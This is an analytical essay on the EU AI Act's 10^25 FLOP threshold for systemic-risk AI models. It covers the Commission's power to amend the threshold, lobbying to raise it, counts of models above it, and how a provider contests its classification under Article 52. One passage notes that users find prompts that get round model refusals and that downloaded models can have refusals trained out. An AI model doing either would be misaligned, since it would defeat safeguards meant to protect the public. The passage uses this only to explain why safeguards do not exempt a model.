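# Contesting and reinterpreting the compute thresholds of the EU AI Act

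## The compute threshold and the formal power to change it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions cover AI systems, meaning finished products, and impose stricter requirements on riskier uses. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is subject to more requirements than a spam filter. A separate chapter covers the large models that such products run on and classifies them mainly by the amount of computation used in training. If a company uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must meet the Act's strictest requirements for models.

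Legislators settled on that number in 2023, and it has not changed since. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change it without a new law. The Commission can also weaken the number's effect without changing it, and companies can argue that it should not apply to them. These two alternatives to a formal change raise a problem of legal certainty, the EU principle that people must be able to foresee how a rule applies to them. If coverage depends on case-by-case judgement, companies and the Commission may end up deciding it between themselves.

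### Models, operations and Article 51

A general-purpose AI model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

Training such a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the total number of operations performed, where one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is one operation. FLOPS with a capital S often means operations per second, and news reports mix the two up. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need a little over 300 years to perform 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand such chips working together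 with no loss of efficiency would need about twelve days. A run of that size cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Data on AI Models* from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and the compute used to train them.

Article 51 of the Act sets out when a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk. Under the current text, which the Commission publishes online as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standardised tests of what models can do). A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision, known as designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent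 experts. It must consider the criteria in an annex, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the number of registered users, and training compute, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The 10^25 figure belongs to the first route to classification, where the legal test is a model's capability rather than its training compute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP passes that test, unless the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) shows otherwise.

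The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the best models improve. The training-compute threshold used as a proxy for that standard is still 10^25 floating-point operations in 2026. Most of the argument over the threshold comes from this mismatch.

Classifying a model as systemic-risk adds to its provider's obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with exemptions for some open-source models. Those exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models. According to Out-Law, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at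 EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The provider's first obligation is to tell the Commission, within two weeks at most, that the model meets the threshold or is going to.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

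### Why a number, and why a presumption

If legislators had relied on the capability test alone, an evaluator would have to compare a model with the most advanced ones, using benchmarks that quickly become outdated, and could do so only once the model existed. A company, however, knows in advance that it will exceed the compute threshold. Developers plan large training runs long before they begin and set aside the chips for them, as the Act's preamble notes.

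Even companies that wanted a higher threshold accepted this reasoning. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes capability evaluations as the best measure in principle but backs compute as the best of the simple quantities. It argues that data volume is a poor guide because quality matters more, and that investment is an even less direct measure of what a model can do. It adds that models reach top benchmark scores too fast and that there is no standard way of using benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring training compute either.

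Training compute and capability are correlated, but only loosely. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so researchers at Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores and checked the method on models whose compute they already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Errors like these matter most for models near the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, but Epoch's method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, which is over.

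A legislator can use an imperfect proxy like this in more than one way. The simplest is a fixed rule that covers every model above 10^25 FLOP and none below it, with no opportunity to contest the result. Such a rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it misclassifies models whenever compute doesn't match capability. The opposite extreme is an open standard that has no number and covers any model with high-impact capabilities. In principle this classifies every model correctly, but a company cannot be sure whether its model is covered until a regulator or a court has examined it.

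A rebuttable presumption combines elements of a fixed rule and an open standard. Crossing the threshold settles the matter unless the affected party disproves what is presumed from it. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out mediocre. Under a fixed rule, the company would have the full set of duties regardless of the model's quality. Under an open standard, it would have none until somebody established that the model was among the best. Under Article 51(2), the model starts out inside the regime, and the company has to persuade the Commission that it doesn't belong there. It is sensible to put the burden on the company, since it knows far more about its model than the Commission does.

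A model below 10^25 is not presumed harmless, and the Commission can still designate it. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whether its model was above or below the threshold.

### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding measure the Commission uses to change non-essential parts of a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can veto it. The Commission can also use this power to add to the benchmarks and indicators, so it could supplement the compute threshold with capability measures as well as raise or lower it.

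"Shall" obliges the Commission to update the threshold, but "when necessary" lets it judge when that duty arises. The paragraph contains no date, review interval or formula, such as a fixed share of the largest known training run. It gives two examples of developments that might call for a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Both have been happening at once, but they support opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if they let a developer reach the frontier with less compute, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it because more companies can train ordinary models above 10^25.

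Under Article 97, the Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it at least nine months before that period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies both institutions, which have three months to object but cannot amend the act. Either can extend the period by another three months, or both can clear the act early. An act that reached them in early December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if either extended the period, after months of drafting and consultation before notification.

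This is quick by the standards of EU lawmaking. In 2026 the legislators could also have changed the threshold by the slower route of amending the Act itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act in dozens of places to reduce the burden of complying with it, but left the threshold unchanged. Its list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 51 and Article 52, which contains the procedure for contesting the classification, remain as they were in 2024. The Omnibus rewrote parts of Article 97 only to add delegated powers over other matters, and the power over the threshold keeps the same starting date and objection period. In the Service Desk's version of the Act, consolidated at 27 July 2026, Article 51 has no amendment marks.

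### The campaign to raise the threshold

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently and update it by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, published by the regulatory news service MLex). The same document called for a "legislative pause" that would leave existing laws unchanged. The two requests are compatible because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

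France had a domestic company, Mistral, to consider. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. These estimates are low-precision, but if they are roughly right, both models were just over the threshold, and a tenfold increase would have put them well below it. Germany also wanted a higher threshold, and according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms. The industry paper in the German lobby register called for raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025.

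The case became more complicated in January 2025, when DeepSeek drew wide attention with a model that it said had cost a fraction of what its competitors spent. That spring Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier said that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks and capability indicators, but did not say whether it should go up or down. In Out-Law's own analysis, an increase would suit the Commission's new enthusiasm for cutting red tape, while a decrease would recognise what DeepSeek had shown.

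Support for a higher compute threshold extends beyond industry and sympathetic governments. On 10 July 2025 the independent experts who had drafted the risk-related parts of the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, published a statement that also called for one. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises their other requests: regular reviews of the code, enforcement priorities for new cutting-edge capabilities, and a dramatic increase in the staff of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. These requests suggest a motive quite unlike the French one, since an understaffed office will do more good by watching a few frontier models closely than by processing paperwork for dozens of ageing ones.

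Bertuzzi reported at the end of that month that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and the addition of a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers argue that their model is an exception, so Bengio and the others presumably wanted something more developed than the few lines in Article 52.

At that point a change looked close. The Commission promised to brief national governments on its plans at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It also indicated that it preferred not to tie the threshold to the wider simplification of EU digital law. The Commission meant to deal with the threshold separately, by delegated act, which helps to explain why the Omnibus did not address it a year later.

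In February 2026 MLex saw an internal Commission note that ranked the year's secondary legislation under the AI Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays MLex's report, the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, ranked below the procedural rules for enforcement against model providers. The Commission had moved the "systemic-risk criteria", most likely those in the annex that governs designation, down the list. Prioritising a review did not commit the Commission to changing the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that as of 9 April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite urging from experts and governments. Enforcement began in August with the old threshold in place, and as of early December 2026 there is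 no public sign of a delegated act to replace it.

The Commission has most likely left the threshold unchanged because every available change has a drawback and waiting has had almost none. Raising the threshold would have looked like a concession to industry and to two large member states just as models were becoming much more capable, while lowering it would have enraged the same governments. Adding capability benchmarks is probably the best option on the merits, but it requires tests that will still distinguish between models a year or two later, and nobody has reliably managed to choose such tests. The Commission also could not enforce the duties until August 2026, so a badly set threshold did limited harm before then.

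### How many models are above the line

The case for raising the threshold depends on how many models exceed it, and the published counts appear to conflict. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It counts a base model once, however many variants the developer or others later make from it. The list dates from the middle of 2025. Its newest entries are from about that time, and *Data on AI Models* gives "over 30" as the figure for June of that year.

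Two later reports appear to show a sudden jump in the number of models above the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, published on a website in April 2026, counts 12 and cites Epoch AI. Twelve days after the date of that count, the same website put the total at more than 30. Tech Jack Solutions' *The 44x Problem* says a burst of new releases or a change in Epoch's method could explain the increase, but confirms neither.

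There was probably no jump. The figure of "more than 30" matches what Epoch AI had already published for June 2025. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from exactly twelve developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. The figure of 12 may therefore be a count of companies that was misreported second-hand as a count of models. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than eighteen or more large models appearing in under two weeks.

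Neither figure is a good estimate for the end of 2026. During 2024, developers announced about two models above the threshold each month. If that pace had merely held, the total would now be close to 70. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

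None of these is a count of the models that the law treats as posing systemic risk, either. Epoch AI works from public information and often has to guess. Its 33 models include one that was still in training and several video generators. It had no compute figures for the video generators, so it went by the quality of their output and their developers' resources.

Of the 33 models on the list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold in the summer of 2025, as the industry requested, the other 23 would have dropped out of the presumption. Some of them were obsolete by then, but others, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were not.

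The relief would not have lasted, either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It counts a model as notable if it advances the state of the art, is widely used or cited, or matters historically. Extrapolating recent trends, its researchers expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 in their cautious scenario to 528 in their aggressive one. They concluded that a regulator with a compute threshold must either keep raising the threshold or cope with a large number of models.

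Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold, compared with about twice the threshold for GPT-4 in 2023. At fivefold annual growth, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about seventeen months of growth, and the objection period alone can take up six of those months.

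Even if the Commission readily used its formal power to change the threshold, it would always lag behind AI development, and it has not yet used that power. A growing number of models exceed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but are far from the frontier. The presumption is rebuttable to allow for such cases. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the classification of its own model and ask the Commission to accept it as an exception. The Commission can also leave the figure unchanged and publish its interpretation of what counts towards it, as it did in non-binding guidelines on 18 July 2025.

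## How a provider contests systemic-risk status, step by step

Suppose a company called Tamarind is about to train a language model to sell in the EU. It has reserved the chips and expects to use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30% over the threshold. Tamarind doubts that its model will come close to the best on the market, and it wants to avoid the duties that come with systemic-risk status.

Article 52 of the Act sets out the procedure for contesting systemic-risk status, and the European Commission publishes the current text online as *Article 52*. The article is short, so most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* of 18 July 2025.

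### Before training starts

Under the Commission's Guidelines, Tamarind must estimate its model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities. Suppose it finishes the estimate on Monday 1 March 2027 and learns that the model will cross the threshold. It must then notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest, even though the run won't begin until April.

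Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare and lets the company start talking with the Office before the model is on sale. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, adds that once a developer has released an open-source model for anyone to download, it may be too late to put some of the required measures in place.

If Tamarind had expected to use only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have had to notify the Commission, but the Commission would still have expected it to monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats anything a company later does to its own model as development of the same model. A large round of extra training after release could therefore push the total over 10^25, and Tamarind would then have two weeks to notify the Commission.

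The notification can be brief. The Commission wants the compute figure in FLOP, to two significant figures (Tamarind writes 1.3 × 10^25), and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

Tamarind wants to avoid systemic-risk status, so it attaches its objections. Under Article 52(2), a provider may present arguments "with its notification" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Tamarind's obvious argument is that the model won't have high-impact capabilities. There is no model to test yet, so Tamarind has to rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models.

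### The draft decision and the right to reply

The Commission then decides whether to accept the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it first sends Tamarind a draft of the decision letter so that the company can respond. Tamarind also has a right to see its file. The Guidelines base both rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. The final decision must give reasons, whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

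The Guidelines don't specify how long Tamarind has to respond to the draft, but another part of the Act may set a minimum. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's database of legislation, an authority must hear a company before deciding against it and give it at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The authority must also state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company about the available remedies and their time limits.

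It isn't certain that Article 94 covers a dispute over classification. Its wording isn't limited to particular kinds of decision, but it belongs to the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement, and its accompanying recital is about monitoring compliance and investigating possible infringements. The Commission doesn't mention Article 94 where it explains how to contest a classification. The broad reading seems better, because a rejection is plainly a decision against a provider and ten working days is not much to ask. Even if Article 94 didn't apply, the Commission would risk a challenge under the Charter if it allowed much less time.

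Access to the file could be a bigger problem. Whether Tamarind's model is among the most advanced depends on how it compares with other companies' models, and some of the Commission's information about them may be confidential. The Guidelines say only that access must respect confidentiality and business secrets.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, Tamarind normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

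### When the duties start and stop

Filing arguments with the Commission doesn't suspend any duties either. Suppose Tamarind's training run begins on 1 April 2027, lasts 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate. Counting only that run, the total passes 10^25 on 16 June, the 77th day. From then on Tamarind has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, whether or not the Commission has replied.

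If the Commission rejects the arguments on 1 October, it confirms duties that have already applied for fifteen weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also dates these duties from the moment the model meets the compute threshold. A company that waited for the decision before doing any risk assessment would have been in breach the whole time.

If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 October, Tamarind's duties end on the day it learns of the decision. Acceptance isn't backdated, so the duties still applied from 16 June until then. Tamarind would avoid them altogether only if the Commission accepted its arguments before 16 June.

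This is the Commission's reading, and a court might disagree. Article 52(3) covers only rejection, so the rules on acceptance come entirely from the Guidelines. If Tamarind proves that its model never had high-impact capabilities, its lawyers could argue that the model never met the legal test, so the company never had the duties. The wording of Article 52(2) counts against this argument, since it describes an exception for a model that does meet the requirement. In practice, the Commission is unlikely to fine a company for those fifteen weeks after agreeing that its model was harmless, but Tamarind would be unwise to count on that.

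Even after an acceptance, Tamarind must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they will. Suppose it told the Commission that the model would score well below the leading models on programming tests, and further training then brings it level with them. Tamarind has to report that, and the Commission may turn its acceptance into a rejection. The same applies if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Even if nothing changes and Tamarind was candid, the Commission can designate the model later.

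### Designation

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) even if it is below the threshold, and the duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider. Under Article 52(1), it can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but didn't. In that case the duties run from the moment the model met the high-impact condition, and the provider also risks a fine.

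When designating a model under Article 52(4), the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They include the model's size, data, compute and user numbers, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can work and the tools it can access. One criterion has its own presumption. A model made available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach.

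This presumption is weaker than the one based on compute. It settles one of seven criteria, and the model has no systemic-risk status until the Commission designates it. Still, 10,000 is a low number in a market with tens of millions of businesses. If Tamarind persuaded the Commission that its model was unremarkable and then attracted 12,000 European firms with a low price, the Commission could consider designating the model because of its reach.

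Tamarind could reply with good reason that signing up more customers shouldn't turn a model without high-impact capabilities into a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Commission itself relies on that definition when it lets providers avoid systemic-risk status by showing that their models lack such capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) partly supports this view. It argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

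The Act also gives some support to the opposite view. Recital 111 treats a significant impact on the market through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact". A provider that the Commission designated purely for its popularity would have a real case to take to court, but might not win.

The Commission might also use designation for small specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It relies on the model's state-of-the-art results and on the type of data it handles, since Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. But ESM3 would first have to qualify as a general-purpose model, and it is hard to see protein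 design as a wide range of distinct tasks.

A "qualified alert" from the new scientific panel can lead to a designation. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the panel's founding regulation, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take measures such as requesting information from the provider.

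The European Commission's *Article 90* lists two grounds for an alert: the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks. An alert based only on the Article 51 conditions therefore doesn't fit its wording, but this makes little difference because the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative after reading the alert.

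Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

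### The missing deadline

Tamarind has two weeks to notify the Commission, but neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's answer. Delay burdens the provider far more than the Commission, because the provider has to carry out the duties while it waits. Better models released during the wait don't strengthen Tamarind's case, because the Commission compares Tamarind's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

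General EU law limits the delay. The Charter gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time. Under the EU treaties, a company can also formally call on the Commission to act and, if the Commission hasn't taken a position within two months, sue it for failing to act. If Tamarind called on the Commission on 15 June, three months after notifying, it could sue in mid-August. By then it would have been subject to the duties for two months, and training would have ended weeks earlier.

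The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July and in force since 10 August, sets procedural rules for dealing with model providers. Its first article limits it to evaluations of models under Article 92 and proceedings that may lead to a fine under Article 101, so it sets no deadline for decisions under Article 52.

Companies facing a fine have much clearer rights under this regulation than Tamarind has. They get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The outside lawyers and technical experts they name can normally read the documents in the file without redactions if they keep the contents to themselves. That arrangement would suit a dispute over how Tamarind's model compares with its rivals'. A company facing a fine for never notifying its model would therefore have better-defined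 rights of defence than one that notified on time.

Article 12 of the regulation, on calculating time limits, and Article 13, on setting and extending them, are worded more broadly and refer to time limits under the AI Act generally. If the Commission gave Tamarind ten working days to answer the draft letter, Tamarind could cite Article 13 to ask for more time. However, the Commission adopted the regulation under powers that concern only evaluations and fines, so it is doubtful that either article applies to Article 52. Even if they do, they don't set a deadline for the Commission's decision.

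### Arguments after the notification

Article 52(2) requires any arguments to be submitted with the notification, so Tamarind has to make its case when it has the least evidence. By August 2027 it could run benchmarks on the finished model, but neither the Act nor the Guidelines provide for new arguments at that point. The duty to renotify applies only to providers whose arguments the Commission has already accepted.

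Oddly, the timing can help a company that underestimates its compute. If it expects to stay just under the threshold but crosses it late in training, it notifies at that point and can attach real test results, while Tamarind, which correctly estimated from the start that it would cross, has only forecasts to attach.

The problem is less serious while a case is still open. Nothing in Article 52 forbids a provider from adding evidence to arguments that it filed on time. If the Commission plans to reject those arguments, the provider can submit actual scores in its reply to the draft letter. A slow decision could even help Tamarind, since the finished model might be available for testing by then. A provider that attached no arguments to its notification has no open case to add to. Any company that thinks its model might disappoint should therefore file whatever arguments it has with its notification,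 even if they are thin.

### Models that the frontier has overtaken

Suppose the Commission rejects Tamarind's arguments in 2027 because the model is close to the frontier. By 2029 many other models are far better. The standard for high-impact capabilities has risen with them, so Tamarind's model almost certainly no longer meets it. But the model's training compute is still 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption still applies, and Tamarind already used its opportunity to rebut it in 2027.

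A reassessment would solve the problem, but only providers whose models the Commission designated "pursuant to paragraph 4" can request one under Article 52(5). That excludes models covered because of their compute and models designated because their providers failed to notify. The preamble and the Guidelines also mention reassessment only for designated models. The result is strange, because a provider can request a review every six months if the Commission has individually examined its model and found that it poses systemic risk, but not if the model is covered because of its compute.

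Lawyers could argue that a model should lose the classification once it stops meeting the conditions, because Article 51 classifies a model that "meets" one of them, in the present tense. Under the reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a model must actually pose a systemic risk to be covered, so an obsolete one should eventually drop out. Both arguments concern the test for classification, but Tamarind has no procedure for getting the Commission to apply that test again. If it stopped complying because it believed its model no longer qualified, it would risk a fine.

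EU courts have accepted in other fields that substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to re-examine a final decision. Tamarind could try this, since it has a rejection decision to reopen. A provider that never filed arguments would have a harder time, because its model is covered by operation of law and there is no Commission decision to re-examine.

The law firm Bird & Bird's commentary, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls the procedure for contesting classification a key contribution of the Guidelines and describes the right to challenge a designation as similar. It doesn't discuss the problems of the missing deadline, late arguments or models that have fallen behind.

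Tamarind could withdraw the model from the EU market or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. It could also keep the model on sale and scale back its safety measures, since the Commission expects them to be proportionate to the risk and an outdated model may need little attention. That would reduce the cost of compliance, but the AI Office would have to agree that Tamarind was still doing enough.

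Providers of much older models may have a better chance. According to the European Commission, companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. If that grace period covers notification, as its wording suggests, the provider of a model from GPT-4's generation could notify the Commission in the summer of 2027 and attach its arguments. The Commission would then compare a 2023 model with the best models of 2027, so the provider should win easily.

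## What a provider must prove about its model

A provider that contests systemic-risk status can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, so the presumption drawn from training compute is wrong in its case. Or it can concede that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission recognises both arguments in its Guidelines, but it has left almost no room for the second to succeed.

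### A frontier model that poses no systemic risk

Suppose Tamarind's model matches the best on the market, but it refuses to help anyone build a weapon, and Tamarind monitors its use for abuse. In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the Commission refuses to accept such safeguards as grounds for an exception, whether they are in place or only planned. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Tamarind can count the safeguards towards its duties as a systemic-risk provider.

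The Commission is right about this. The duties exist to make providers put safeguards in place. If having safeguards ended the duties, Tamarind could stop checking whether its safeguards worked as soon as it won its case. Safeguards are also fragile. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals, and anyone who can download a model can try to train the refusals out of it.

Any other argument has to be based on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A provider that concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities can still dispute that the risk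 would have such an impact or could spread in this way.

Tamarind could say that it has few customers, but a model with little reach can still qualify because of foreseeable harm. If Tamarind has few customers because it vets them, the Commission could also call the vetting a safeguard. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation.

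Tamarind would find it even harder to argue that no serious harm is foreseeable. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tamarind would have to show that a model as capable as the world's best creates none of these risks, even without its safeguards.

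A difficult case would arise if Tamarind removed virology from its model's training data. The model's lack of virology knowledge is arguably one of the "specific characteristics" that Article 52(2) lets a provider rely on. But the code lists filtering training data as a safety mitigation, and if the Commission took the same view, paragraph 40 would rule the argument out. The lack of knowledge seems closer to a characteristic than to a mitigation, since nobody can switch it off like a content filter, although further training could undo it. Even if the Commission agreed, Tamarind would have dealt with only part of one of the four risks.

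The Commission gives no example of a model for which this kind of argument would succeed, and it is hard to think of one, so in practice providers will have to argue about capability.

### What "manifestly" adds

Under Article 52(2), a provider needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risks. Under paragraph 37 of the Guidelines, when a provider disputes its model's capabilities, the Commission instead looks for sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

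Part of this wording is easier on the provider, because calling a presumption into question takes less than demonstrating the opposite. But "manifestly" removes most of that advantage, since the doubt has to be obvious. Suppose Tamarind's model ranks thirtieth in the world on mathematics, twelfth on programming and eighth on science questions. After weeks of work, a neutral expert might conclude that it probably isn't among the most advanced. That could be enough under the Act's wording, but a tentative conclusion that takes weeks to reach is hardly manifest. If the model ranked below fortieth on everything, Tamarind should win under either wording.

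The phrase also appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, and the General Court has read it strictly there. The word "manifestly" isn't in Article 52, so a provider that lost a close case could argue in court that the Commission had raised the standard without authority.

The higher standard is hardest to meet for a provider that files before training, because it has to rely on a forecast. Unless the predicted gap to the frontier is much larger than the forecast's margin of error, the doubt won't be obvious.

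### The moving yardstick

In paragraph 38, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "the most advanced models" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP in the meantime, so each year the provider of a model just above it has a better case that the model isn't among the most advanced.

In 2023, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as Tamarind, would have used about two-thirds as much compute as the best model in the world, GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its provider would have had very little basis for contesting its classification. By late 2026, the same model would be much further behind the frontier. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took nearly forty times as much compute. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the biggest of late 2026 used several hundred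 times as much.

If the provider trained the model in 2023 and never updated it, it is probably much less capable than a model trained with the same compute in 2026, because training methods have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there is so little data. Even if the compute needed only halves each year, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve in late 2026 what took more than 10^26 FLOP in early 2023.

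The new model would therefore probably be well ahead of GPT-4. It would still be far behind the frontier, because the leading developers also have better methods, and vastly more compute. A company with unusually efficient methods, as DeepSeek appeared to have in early 2025, would be the exception, so a small compute figure alone can't prove that a model is behind the frontier.

As a result, a model more capable than anything that existed when legislators chose the threshold can escape the strictest duties. This is uncomfortable if the worry is what a model can do, since a model that helps amateurs carry out cyberattacks doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the best reason for a relative standard in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. They point out that a once-risky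 model may stop being risky as society adapts and other AI models help to defend against it. But nothing guarantees that this will happen as fast as the frontier moves. In any case, the Commission has little choice but to apply a relative standard, because the Act's own definition is relative.

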